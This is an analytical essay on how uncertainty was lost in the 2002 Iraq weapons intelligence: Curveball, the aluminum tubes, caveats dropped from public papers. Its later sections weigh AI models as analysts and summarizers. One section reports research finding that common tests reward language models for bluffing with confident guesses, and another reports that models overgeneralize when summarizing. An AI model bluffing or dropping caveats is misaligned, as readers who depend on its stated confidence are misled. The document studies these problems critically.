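Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts out 90 percent sure that the weapons exist, or at odds of 9 to 1. Let m be the probability that inspectors miss the weapons if they exist. If there are none, the inspectors are certain to find nothing, so a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the weapons exist by m.

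| Chance that the inspectors would miss real weapons (m) | Probability of weapons after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% (rounded) |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |

An analyst who thinks Iraq can hide almost anything learns almost nothing from one failed search, but many failed searches should lower the analyst's confidence. Suppose the analyst starts out 90 percent sure that Iraq has the weapons, and each search independently has a 95 percent chance of missing them if they exist. After 30 failed searches, the probability that Iraq has them falls to 66 percent. It would fall less if one good hiding plan could defeat every search.

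The analyst can avoid losing any confidence that Iraq has weapons by raising m, the chance that a search would miss them, after each failed search. Her reasoning would be that Iraq must be hiding things better than she thought. Sometimes that is correct, as it would have been before 1991. To keep her belief open to evidence, she has to estimate m before the search and change it only if she learns something new about how Iraq hides things, which nobody did for the inspections.

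### Was it groupthink?

The Senate committee concluded that "group think" led the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore other evidence. The British security think tank BASIC (2018) notes that Lord Butler's inquiry identified the same problem in Britain.

The psychologist Irving Janis made the term "groupthink" famous in the 1970s while trying to explain why small groups of capable advisers made disastrous decisions, such as President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The committee described groupthink as each member of a group adjusting his opinions to what he believes is the consensus. It found four symptoms in the agencies: they considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, discouraged criticism and rationalized as a group.

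Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The CIA failed to pursue the Medusa rocket's specifications, and the contractors it hired to review the tubes spent one day on them and saw only what the agency provided. The officials who ran the estimate did not send the draft to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody had different views, but the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Energy Department were disputing the CIA's assessment of the tubes at the time.

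Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) objected that the label "groupthink" fits the case poorly. Janis wrote about people who sat in the same room and valued their place in the group. The Iraq analysts worked in several agencies, many of them rivals, and two of those agencies printed long dissents about the aluminum tubes. Foreign services that took no part in the American meetings also believed Iraq had weapons. They shared intelligence with the United States, so they were not fully independent, but pressure to agree with American colleagues is a weak explanation for their views. The clearest sign of conformity comes from the Energy Department, whose analyst admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" against the nuclear judgment. That reluctance could reflect fear of the administration as easily as loyalty to other analysts.

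Jervis's argument is stronger. The committee described the symptoms accurately, but people who start from the same assumption can show most of them without any group pressure. The difference matters for reform because encouraging analysts to speak up can help if they are suppressing doubts, but will do little if they have none.

Jervis also argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He thought that at several points their inferences explained the information better than the alternatives that turned out to be correct. His argument is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons, because Iraq had used or made both, had lied about them and could not account for all its old stocks. An honest analyst could have concluded that Iraq probably had these weapons, but not that it had none.

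On nuclear weapons, however, better methods could have changed the analysts' conclusion as well as their confidence in it. The commission concluded that analysts weighing the evidence even-handedly would have judged the tubes more likely to be for rockets, and that the remaining evidence did not make a persuasive case for a nuclear program. INR reached roughly that position before the war, using the information then available.

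### Do the standard remedies work?

Agencies had formal ways to challenge an assumption long before 2002. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to argue against the prevailing view. A red team is a separate group that attacks an analysis or reasons from the adversary's point of view. The Senate committee found that the agencies used neither to question whether Iraq had active programs.

Analysts assigned to argue the opposing case would probably not have changed the CIA's mind. Sincere opponents in the Energy Department and INR, who had real expertise, had already put their objections in writing and failed to change it. An analyst who argues a position because her manager told her to is easier to ignore. A red team might have done better if it had been free to gather its own facts, because the Medusa rocket's specifications would have been harder to dismiss than another opinion.

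The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help her choose between them. She favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table applies the method to the tubes.

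| Evidence | Fits centrifuges? | Fits rockets? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought the tubes secretly | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Yes, as a lie | Yes |
| A tube survived the first spin test | Yes | Yes |
| They matched the tubes in Iraq's 1996 rockets exactly | Only as a coincidence or a disguise | Yes |
| They were more precise than most rockets need | Partly | Yes, if the engineers asked for too much |

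The first three rows drop out, although the CIA had treated them as evidence for centrifuges. The remaining rows favor rockets. But the result depends on who fills in the grid. The CIA's centrifuge analyst, who thought the 1996 tubes were made of a weaker alloy, would have discounted the fourth row, and he would probably have put "no" for rockets in the fifth on the Army center's advice. The method would then have made his wrong answer look more rigorous.

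Experiments give little reason for confidence in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had recently been trained in ACH and used it, while the other had no such training. Both judged how likely several hypotheses were, given the evidence. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities broke the rules of probability more often. Statistical corrections worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent and then averaging the judgments of several analysts reduced the error by 61 percent.

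Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment used their information. Those randomly assigned to use ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any specific evidence came in. The task may have put ACH at a disadvantage, because its base rates were far from equal and using the method does not require considering them. Paying more attention to base rates would not have corrected the Iraq estimate, since Iraq's record pointed toward weapons.

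Two other experiments tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Cheikes and colleagues (2004) used a more complex task than most laboratory studies and found that people's existing beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. In 2016 Whitesmith gave participants a disguised version of a real intelligence case and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which they read the evidence. She notes that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, but argues that this alone does not make them too weak.

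Averaging did best in these experiments, but it would have failed in 2002. It removes mistakes that differ from one analyst to the next, and almost all the agencies' analysts made the same mistake. Techniques meant to correct a bias can also push people too far the other way. The agencies had already overcorrected by resolving after 1991 never to underestimate Iraq again.

### Could an AI analyst have doubted the consensus?

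A language model trained on the public record of 2002 would very probably have started with the analysts' assumption, and a second model probably would have too.

A model might still have done better than the analysts on specific questions. If an analyst had asked whether Iraq had a nuclear program, the model would probably have repeated the consensus. But if she had asked which Iraqi weapon used a tube of this alloy, 81 millimeters across with walls 3.3 millimeters thick, a model with access to the Energy Department's paper could have found the answer in seconds. The Army's rocket analysts did not have that answer in September 2002, a year after the department published it.

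The match alone might not have changed the model's conclusion. If it had also been given the CIA's papers, it could have explained the match as a disguise as fluently as the analysts did. To guard against this, an agency could have the model list what would count against the prevailing view before giving it the evidence. Someone would then have to compare the list with the evidence that came in. Human analysts could do the same, but a program can do it for every important judgment and keep a record.

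Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a more immediate danger. In September 2002 the officials who drafted the nuclear section took most of its text on rebuilding the program from recent CIA and DIA papers. The CIA plans to have AI "coworkers" draft key judgments. If the agency gives them its earlier assessments, they may carry old conclusions into new drafts in the same way, and the analyst who reviews a draft would then start from those conclusions too.

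Agencies can test whether past assessments are driving a new estimate more easily with a model than with an analyst, who cannot forget last year's estimate. An agency could run the model on the same raw reports many times, with no memory carried over between runs, including or leaving out the earlier assessments and changing the order of the reports. If the model's estimate drops sharply without the earlier assessments, it depends more on past opinion than on evidence.

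A model can also produce many alternative explanations, but this could narrow analysts' thinking if every agency asks the same model and gets the same list, since analysts may stop looking for explanations that are not on it. An analyst can reduce this risk by writing down her own explanations first. Agencies should also be careful about having one model criticize another, because Goel and colleagues found that models judge similar models leniently, which would make a model a poor devil's advocate against one like itself.

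The agencies had an alternative explanation in 2002, because the Energy Department had been arguing since the previous year that the aluminum tubes were for rockets. Analysts could dismiss a machine's objection even more easily than the department's, because no colleague's reputation would depend on it. A model might be more useful if it identified the missing fact that would best distinguish between the explanations, and if the agency then required someone to obtain it. In this case, the missing fact was the specifications of the Medusa rocket.

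Current models' training data includes how the Iraq story ended, and they may recognize the case even if it is disguised, as Whitesmith disguised it for her participants. A cleaner test would train a model only on text written before October 2002 and give it the raw reports. That model would probably reach the same conclusions as the agencies on chemical and biological weapons, where no agency dissented in the Key Judgments. It would have a better chance of being right about the tubes, because the documents that matched them to Iraq's rockets already existed.

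## How uncertainty was lost between the first report and the final reader

In September 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iraq had likely resumed making some chemical weapons agents, but that there was "no reliable information" on the subject. On October 1 it joined the other agencies in a classified estimate that introduced the same claim with a weaker caveat, "we assess". The public paper of October 4 left out that caveat and stated as fact that Iraq had resumed production.

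### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed part of this loss of uncertainty on layering, which it defined as building an assessment mainly on previous judgments, without substantial new reporting. The committee considered the practice legitimate, since analysts often have to connect scattered reports. Layering becomes misleading when analysts leave the uncertainty of the earlier judgments out of the new one.

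The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile is the clearest example. In spring 2002, satellite images showed a tanker truck at a small, guarded ammunition store in the Republican Guard's al-Musayyib barracks. Analysts identified it as a decontamination vehicle of the kind that accompanied Iraq's chemical weapons before the Gulf War. Cargo trucks came and went, and someone later graded the soil around the store, an act that could have hidden evidence. Iraqi officials had also stalled UN inspectors at the barracks in 1997. According to *Case Study*, imagery analysts saw similar suspicious signs at about 11 sites.

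The analysts inferred from the truck that Iraq was moving chemical munitions. But the government's imagery agency noted in July 2002 that the truck might also be present during other activity. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that such trucks can carry water in case of fire, a danger at any ammunition depot. Grading the soil is also a common precaution against fire.

The analysts then reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made new agent to fill them. This did not follow, because any chemical munitions on the trucks could have been artillery shells that Iraq had filled with mustard agent before the Gulf War. More than 550 of those shells were never accounted for by UN inspectors, who judged in 1998 that the agent was still usable. No one knew which agents Iraq was supposedly producing, either. The estimate named mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and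 VX because Iraq had made them before and analysts thought it still could.

Several informants had reported renewed production, but analysts rated none of them highly reliable and told the committee that the trucks were the main basis for the judgment. One report, according to *Case Study*, said a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin, though castor beans yield ricin, an unrelated poison.

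Finally, the analysts concluded that if Iraq had resumed production, its stockpile must have grown. They took 100 tons, the top of their previous range, as the new minimum. The maximum of 500 tons roughly matched what Iraq had held at the time of the Gulf War. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that the 500-ton figure had been calculated "very poorly". He did not dissent, because he thought it plausible as an upper limit.

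Suppose each of the three inferences in such a chain has an 80 percent chance of being right if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. At 90 percent per inference it is 73 percent, and at 60 percent it is only 22. Directive 203, the American standard for intelligence analysis, now assigns percentage ranges to terms such as "likely". On its scale, 80 percent is the top of "likely" and 51 percent is a "roughly even chance", so an analyst who remembers only the last inference will write "likely" when the whole chain has only a roughly even chance of being right.

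The 51 percent is the probability that this chain of reasoning can support on its own. It is not the overall probability that Iraq had chemical weapons, because Iraq could have had them even if the trucks were carrying ordinary shells. The Iraq Survey Group later found other plausible explanations for the truck movements.

According to *Case Study*, a CIA analyst told the presidential commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on the confidence about biological ones. Some chemical weapons analysts at times doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but reports of hidden mobile germ plants helped persuade them that it was hiding a chemical program as well. Most of those reports came from Curveball, so his fabricated claims helped support the judgment about chemical weapons, which he had not described.

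### From "could have" to "has"

The wording on biological weapons grew firmer over about four years. The table follows it through the documents and testimony that *Case Study* quotes.

| Date | What the agencies told policymakers |
|---|---|
| After inspectors left in December 1998 | No reliable intelligence shows renewed production, but Iraq will probably expand its biological work |
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work to develop and produce" agents |
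| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which the agencies cannot confirm |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| Late September 2002 | "We know" Iraq can make agents in mobile units (George Tenet, to senators) |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

By October 2001 the CIA's weapons center had stopped hedging, although it was still relying on the single source of December 2000.

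The effect of the word "credible" also changed, though analysts apparently meant only "technically plausible" by it. In December 2000 it appeared with the phrase "a single source", which gave readers a reason to be careful. The October 2002 estimate left out that phrase, and did not mention that no American agency had been able to question Curveball or that his handlers had found him hard to control.

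Small choices of wording also removed uncertainty elsewhere. The sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appeared only in the estimate's Key Judgments. The official who oversaw the chemical section told the Senate committee that he had meant it as a summary of the main text. Analysts from several agencies said afterwards that it should have begun with "we judge that". The estimate also said that Iraq had "procured" chemicals for weapons, when nearly all the reports showed only that it had tried to.

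In another passage, the agencies wrote that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. The DIA had proposed deleting "primarily" at the drafting meeting but did not think the point worth a dissent. A CIA analyst later told the committee that she and her colleagues had not believed it either. Several analysts blamed the three-week deadline for errors like this, though most said more time would not have changed their main conclusions.

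Careful wording in the main text could not make up for this, because many readers stop at the Key Judgments. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length. *Case Study* suggests that this length made the evidence seem plentiful and so encouraged people to rely on the summary.

### What the public paper left out

Officials started the public paper before the classified estimate existed. In May 2002 a White House committee of senior deputies asked for a paper on Iraq's weapons, and a CIA analyst wrote a draft. When the intelligence officer in charge decided the draft's summary was too weak, his staff replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's Key Judgments.

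The same officer had told the drafter to avoid the word "we" because he did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. If it did not, "we" would refer to nobody. He told the Senate committee that the change was purely stylistic, and that a section headed "Key Judgments" obviously contained judgments. But deleting "we judge that" also deletes "judge", the word that marks the sentence as an opinion. The agencies had avoided this problem in their 1998 public paper on Iraq, which used "we" only once and expressed doubt with phrases such as "Iraq could" and "Iraq probably".

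| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly as much as 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
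| Date of a nuclear weapon | The State Department's intelligence bureau offers an alternative view | No alternative view |
| Drones | The Air Force disagrees that they are mainly for biological or chemical attack | "Most analysts" think one is probably for biological attack |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq would try it if the regime's survival were at stake, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could use such weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

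The DIA had accepted the stockpile figures because it considered the sentence "sufficiently caveated". The public paper then left out the caveat, and its readers could not know that the DIA had agreed only to the qualified claim.

The paper's claim that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were meant for centrifuges was also misleading. Four of the agencies involved analyzed intelligence of every kind, and they were split two against two. There was a majority only because the count included the agencies that intercept communications and process satellite images, which do not do that kind of analysis. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, disagreed with the majority.

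Officials told the committee that they never describe disagreements between agencies in public documents, because the country concerned could learn which cover story Americans would believe. The rule is reasonable in general, but Iraq had already told inspectors in 1996 that it used such aluminum tubes in rockets, so describing the disagreement about them in the public paper would have revealed little.

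### Headlines for the president

The President's Daily Brief left even less space to express doubt. *Case Study* reports that the Brief's articles often failed to explain the uncertainty behind a judgment, or even to mention it. Their titles had no room for qualifications and were sometimes more alarming than the text beneath them.

The way officials used the brief added to the problem. When a reader asked a follow-up question, the answer usually came back as another article, which other readers might also see. One official's interest in Iraq could therefore bring his colleagues more articles on Iraq without any new evidence. The commission also thought that months of confident articles might have led readers to take the October estimate as more confident than the analysts intended. It saw only a limited selection of the articles, and the White House refused to show the Senate committee any,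 so outsiders cannot tell how typical these faults were.

### Britain's 45 minutes

At the end of August 2002, MI6 circulated a report that Iraqi chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 45 minutes. The source had worked with MI6 for some time, but he was passing on what an Iraqi officer had said. The 45 minutes referred to how fast troops could bring munitions forward from nearby stores. Officials who worked on the report took it to mean battlefield weapons, such as shells, rather than missiles that could reach another country.

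The Joint Intelligence Committee included the claim in a classified assessment on September 9. The assessment mentioned the forward storage sites and gave a range of 20 to 45 minutes, but it did not identify the weapons. The government's dossier of September 24 omitted the storage sites and the 20-minute figure. Tony Blair's foreword said that some of the weapons would be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them", according to The Herald.

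The claim also became firmer between drafts. An early version of the main text said that the Iraqi military "may be able to" deploy the weapons in that time, while the summary made the claim without "may". Blair's communications director pointed out the mismatch, and the committee's chairman removed it by strengthening the main text, though he could equally have weakened the summary. Newspapers then reported that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes, which was not in the original report.

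Lord Butler's inquiry concluded that the intelligence committee should not have used the report in its own assessment or in the dossier without stating what it was believed to refer to, according to The Independent. Stinson reports that Butler also said the unexplained claim led to suspicions that officials had chosen it for its "eye-catching character". Butler criticised the dossier as a whole for leaving out the committee's warnings about the limits of its information, and he thought its language might have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case", as RFE/RL (2004) quotes him.

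Blair defended the dossier in Parliament on July 20, 2004 (Hansard, 2004). His critics had cited an assessment that called the intelligence on Iraqi weapons "sporadic and patchy". He replied that the assessment dated from March 2002, six months before the dossier, and that more intelligence had arrived since. That was true, but the new intelligence included the 45-minute report and the claims of MI6's "source on trial", and both failed later checks.

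Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, had told an earlier inquiry that the 45-minute report was a "piece of well-sourced intelligence", according to The Independent. By the time Butler reported, MI6 had begun to doubt the chain of people who had passed it on. In October 2004 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that MI6 had withdrawn the report. The dossier's version would have been misleading even if the source had been reliable, because it had dropped the detail that the weapons were for the battlefield.

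### Whether language models keep the caveats

The closest evidence on whether AI systems preserve doubt when they summarize comes from a study of scientific summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research justified. For example, a summary overgeneralizes if it changes "the drug helped the patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients."

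Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were the worst, overgeneralizing in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in summaries written by models as in those written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

The last finding is a reason not to assume that progress will solve the problem, but it does not describe the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. The experiment also measured a different kind of caveat from those lost in the Iraq case. Scientific summaries usually lose limits on scope, such as which patients took part, whereas the public paper on Iraq lost words about probability and the names of agencies that disagreed. A model that is good at keeping one kind could still lose the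 other.

An agency could cheaply test whether a model keeps the qualifications in the reports it summarizes. It could write invented reports with known qualifications, have the model summarize them, and count how often phrases such as "probably", "a single source" or "one agency disagrees" survive. Because Directive 203 standardizes the words for probability, ordinary software could do much of the counting. The agency should repeat the test with instructions that busy offices give, such as "be concise" or "avoid the first person". In 2002 an instruction about style led writers to remove the caveats from one public paper, and a model given the same instruction would apply it to every document it handled.

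The test should also penalize needless hedging. If a model adds "may" to every sentence, the reader can no longer tell the weak judgments from the strong ones.

### What a model's confidence is worth

Preserving a statement of confidence helps the final reader only if that confidence was accurate. A person or model is calibrated if the claims they rate as 80 percent likely turn out to be true about 80 percent of the time. The October estimate contained too few high-confidence judgments to measure calibration, but an agency could measure a language model's calibration by testing it on thousands of questions.

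An AI model can express confidence in two ways, which may not match. It calculates a probability for each word it might write next, and software can read these probabilities. It can also write "high confidence" in its answer, as an analyst would. A policymaker would normally see only the written statement. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's internal probabilities matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions closely before it was trained to be a chat assistant, and much less closely afterwards.

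Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that common tests reward models for bluffing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains by guessing. The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold, a model that is right with probability p expects to score p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) by answering. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. With t at 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

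Good calibration on exams would not be enough for intelligence work. Exam questions have answers that somebody knows, and the public record often contains them. Questions about a hidden weapons program differ on both counts, and the truth may take years to emerge. Agencies could measure calibration on questions that events soon settle, such as whether a country will test a missile within a month. But a model that does well on those could still be overconfident about a secret stockpile.

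### Passing doubt from one model to the next

In an agency that uses AI throughout its work, one model may summarize incoming reports, another may combine the summaries, and a third may draft the judgment. A later model cannot restore a caveat that an earlier one dropped unless it checks the original report. The rates that Peters and Chin-Yee found allow a rough estimate of the risk. If each summary has a 26 percent chance of losing an important caveat, the chance that the caveat survives three summaries is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or 41 percent. If the chance of losing it each time is 73 percent, its chance of surviving all three is 2 percent. Real chains may do better, because some caveats are harder to overlook than others, and an agency can give later models the original reports as well.

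Agencies could preserve doubt more reliably than they do through prose by attaching a structured, software-readable record to every judgment and requiring each later document to keep it. The table shows what such a record might have contained for renewed chemical production, using the illustrative 80 percent for each inference.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Iraq has resumed making chemical weapons agents |
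| Probability | 64 percent |
| Depends on | The judgment that trucks at al-Musayyib were moving chemical munitions |
| Direct reporting | Several informants, none rated highly reliable |
| Other explanation | The tanker was there for fire safety |

Software could then do the multiplication that analysts neglected. If someone lowered the probability that the trucks carried chemical munitions from 80 to 40 percent, the probability of renewed production would fall to 32 percent and that of a larger stockpile to 26 percent. The software could also block a draft that changes "Iraq probably has weapons" in the record to "Iraq has weapons", or one that omits a dissent. Either check would have stopped the public paper of October 2002 until a named person approved the change.

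But the record is only as accurate as its entries. In 2002 the agencies would have entered "high confidence" for chemical and biological weapons, and the software would have passed that mistake on to every reader. A figure such as 64 percent can also make a guess look like a measurement. The "depends on" field is probably the most useful, since an analyst can fill it in honestly without knowing whether the claim is true. A senator who saw that the entire estimate of new chemical production depended on a tanker truck would not have needed a percentage to question it.

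## Why known doubts did not stop or correct the reporting

Around the time the October 2002 estimate went to press, a German intelligence officer apparently warned the CIA that Curveball might have invented his story. Over the next four months, several CIA officers argued against relying on him. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, and the agencies did not withdraw the reports until May 2004.

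### The lunch and the December meeting

James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's Directorate of Operations, wanted American officers to question Curveball themselves. In late September or early October 2002, his office sent the chief of the division that dealt with Germany, whom Prados identifies as Tyler Drumheller, to ask for access. According to *Case Study*, the division chief told the presidential commission that he raised the request over lunch with the German service's representative, who replied that Curveball was "crazy" and had suffered a nervous breakdown. The representative said he worried that Curveball was a fabricator, but his service would officially deny this to avoid embarrassment.

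According to Prados's summary of Tenet's memoir, the representative later denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. The Los Angeles Times reported that the commission did not interview the German officials who handled the case. Even the milder warning conflicted with the estimate, which attributed the claims about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources".

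Drumheller said he passed the warning to Pavitt's office, his own staff and WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center. Pavitt thought he had probably heard about it only after the invasion. WINPAC's analysts did recall hearing from Drumheller's division that even the Germans did not think Curveball was a good source.

The CIA discussed Curveball's reliability again in December, when it expected the president or another senior official to make a speech about Iraq's weapons. John McLaughlin, then Tenet's deputy, had realized how much depended on Curveball. On December 19 one of his executive assistants called a meeting to settle how far the agency trusted the reports. Drumheller's subordinate Margaret Henoch, whom the commission calls the group chief, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. She recalled telling the meeting what the German had said at lunch.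 WINPAC's biological weapons analyst answered that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and questioned whether Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it.

The analyst won the argument, and the assistant later described her as the "master of" the case and said he looked to her for answers. She probably knew the reports better than anyone else in the room, but Henoch had objected that nobody knew enough about the man. Her supporting source was also weak. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the biological weapons information reported under his name.

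The assistant summarized the meeting in a memorandum the next day. It began with the reasons for believing Curveball and said that the agencies had judged him credible after "an exhaustive review". It mentioned only later, in a section of questions and answers, that the Germans might be "downgrading" their view of him. The analyst, who checked the draft, asked why the Directorate of Operations had not told the analysts about this. The memorandum apparently went no further. The assistant said he would have used it to brief McLaughlin orally, but McLaughlin did not remember hearing about the meeting.

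Henoch said that she and Drumheller then took their concerns to Pavitt and his deputy, Stephen Kappes, and that Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball. Pavitt and Kappes did not recall the meeting, and neither did Drumheller in a later interview. But Pavitt told the commission he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts. Defense HUMINT took the same position, so the two organizations that collected human intelligence both left the analysts to judge a man they had never met.

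On December 20 the Germans again refused access to the source but allowed the United States to use the information publicly if it protected him. McLaughlin later said he had taken this permission as a sign that they trusted the reports, but it showed only that they did not object to publication. Accounts differ on what happened to their letter to Tenet. According to Prados, Tenet wrote that it went to Drumheller and that Drumheller never forwarded it.

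### The days before Powell's speech

In late January 2003, Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from his speech. The CIA asked its station in Germany for transcripts of Curveball's interviews. The station replied on January 27 that it was still trying to get them. It called Curveball "problematical", said nobody had been able to verify his information, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it on such an important subject.

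Henoch saw a draft of the speech and, by her account, could not believe it relied on Curveball. Drumheller said he crossed out the passages based on Curveball's reports and went to see McLaughlin. He recalled telling McLaughlin that the source could be a fabricator, and McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true."

McLaughlin denies that this conversation took place as Drumheller described it. In a statement of April 1, 2005, he said that he had "absolutely no recall" of it, that it was not on his calendar, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if someone had made the doubts clear to him. His calendar did show a meeting with the division chief on January 28, according to a note in *Case Study*, but McLaughlin and one document from the time indicate that it was about something else.

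Two people partly support Drumheller. Henoch remembered him describing the exchange shortly afterwards, and Pavitt remembered hearing that he had raised concerns with McLaughlin around the time of the speech. But neither was present, and both relied on what Drumheller told them. An email he sent to McLaughlin's assistant on February 3 also complicates his account. Its fourth point was a serious warning that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". But the quoted text does not call Curveball a possible fabricator, a word Drumheller says he had already used to McLaughlin in person. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case.

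McLaughlin remembers responding to the doubts by speaking to WINPAC's analyst in January or February. The analyst, who had already rejected the objections in December, strongly assured him that the reporting was credible. On February 3, McLaughlin's assistant asked the station in Germany where Curveball was and how people there would react in the days after the speech. The assistant was worried that the source or the press might embarrass the CIA in public, a separate concern from whether the story was true.

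The doctor who had met Curveball in 2000 put his concerns in writing on February 4, after CIA officials asked him to review the speech. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq weapons task force replied that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. He added that they still owed someone "a sentence or two of warning", but there is no evidence that anyone gave it.

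That night Tenet telephoned Drumheller from New York. Both men agree that he wanted a phone number for another foreign service. Drumheller recalled that Tenet called at about midnight. He said he told Tenet the German reporting had problems, and Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission that he had called in the early evening and that neither of them mentioned Curveball. In his public reply, Tenet said it was "stunning and deeply disturbing" that nobody had brought him the information, if true, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*. In 2011 he repeated that he had learned of the German doubts "too damn late". Joschka Fischer, Germany's former foreign minister, called Tenet's account implausible, as Common Dreams reported.

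Nobody else heard the call, so the dispute over it probably cannot be settled. Even if Drumheller is right, a passing remark to a tired man late at night was a poor way to stop a speech due the next morning.

### Who knew what

Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had described the mobile plants and that other sources had confirmed the account. One of those sources was from the Iraqi National Congress, and the DIA had declared him a fabricator nine months earlier. Powell did not know about the DIA's finding or the doubts about Curveball. In 2005 he said he was "furious and angry" at having been misled, according to The Irish Times' *Commission did not grill Bush on dud intelligence*.

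To keep Curveball's claims out of the speech, an official needed to know both that Curveball's reliability was in doubt and that the biological weapons case depended on him. The table shows what each official said they knew or didn't know, along with conflicting evidence.

| Official | Knew of the doubts? | Knew how much depended on Curveball? |
|---|---|---|
| Drumheller | Yes, since the lunch | Only from late January 2003 |
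| Pavitt | Knew that he was hard to handle | Not before the war |
| Kappes | Yes; he said they were generally known at the CIA | Only after the war |
| WINPAC's analyst | Yes, but rejected them | Yes |
| McLaughlin's assistant | Yes, since the December meeting | Yes |
| McLaughlin | Only a passing reference; Drumheller says he told him more | Yes |
| Tenet | Not until well after the invasion; Drumheller says he warned him | He had cited Curveball to senators in September 2002 |

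Only the analyst and the assistant certainly knew both facts. The analyst believed Curveball, and the assistant deferred to her. In *Case Study*, the commission called the failure to warn Powell a serious failure of management and leadership. It did not blame individuals, because it had taken no testimony under oath and could not resolve the conflicting memories.

The commission also found that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA. Henoch says she told the December meeting about the German's warning, but in her email preparing for the meeting, she wrote that Curveball had some access and was possibly "embellishing, a bit". Careful officers avoid writing down claims they cannot prove, and the Germans had said they would deny the warning. But a superior who read only the written messages would have learned that the source was difficult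 and his story unverified, which is true of many defectors.

McLaughlin argued that if a German official really had called the source a possible fabricator, someone should have issued a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. He also pointed out that nobody objected to the briefings based on the estimate that autumn, or came to him or Tenet after the speech. He is right that a formal notice would have been much harder to ignore than a lunch conversation. However, his own assistant had chaired a meeting about the problem, so at least one person in his office knew of the doubts, even if McLaughlin did not.

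On February 11, six days after the speech, the CIA wrote to Defense HUMINT that nobody had vetted Curveball. The official who received the message was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. A reply meant for colleagues accused the CIA of being "up to their old tricks" and was sent to the CIA by mistake.

### Corrections that came late or not at all

Powell cited a fabricator whose report should have been easy to remove. But Defense HUMINT had not recalled the report or electronically attached its May 2002 warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended the meetings on Powell's speech on February 2 and 3. He said nothing because he did not realize the speech was using that source.

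Recalling the DIA's report might still have left the claim in the estimate. According to a note in *Case Study*, the drafters had taken the claim from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted the man as an unnamed defector. A search for papers citing the DIA's report would therefore have missed the estimate.

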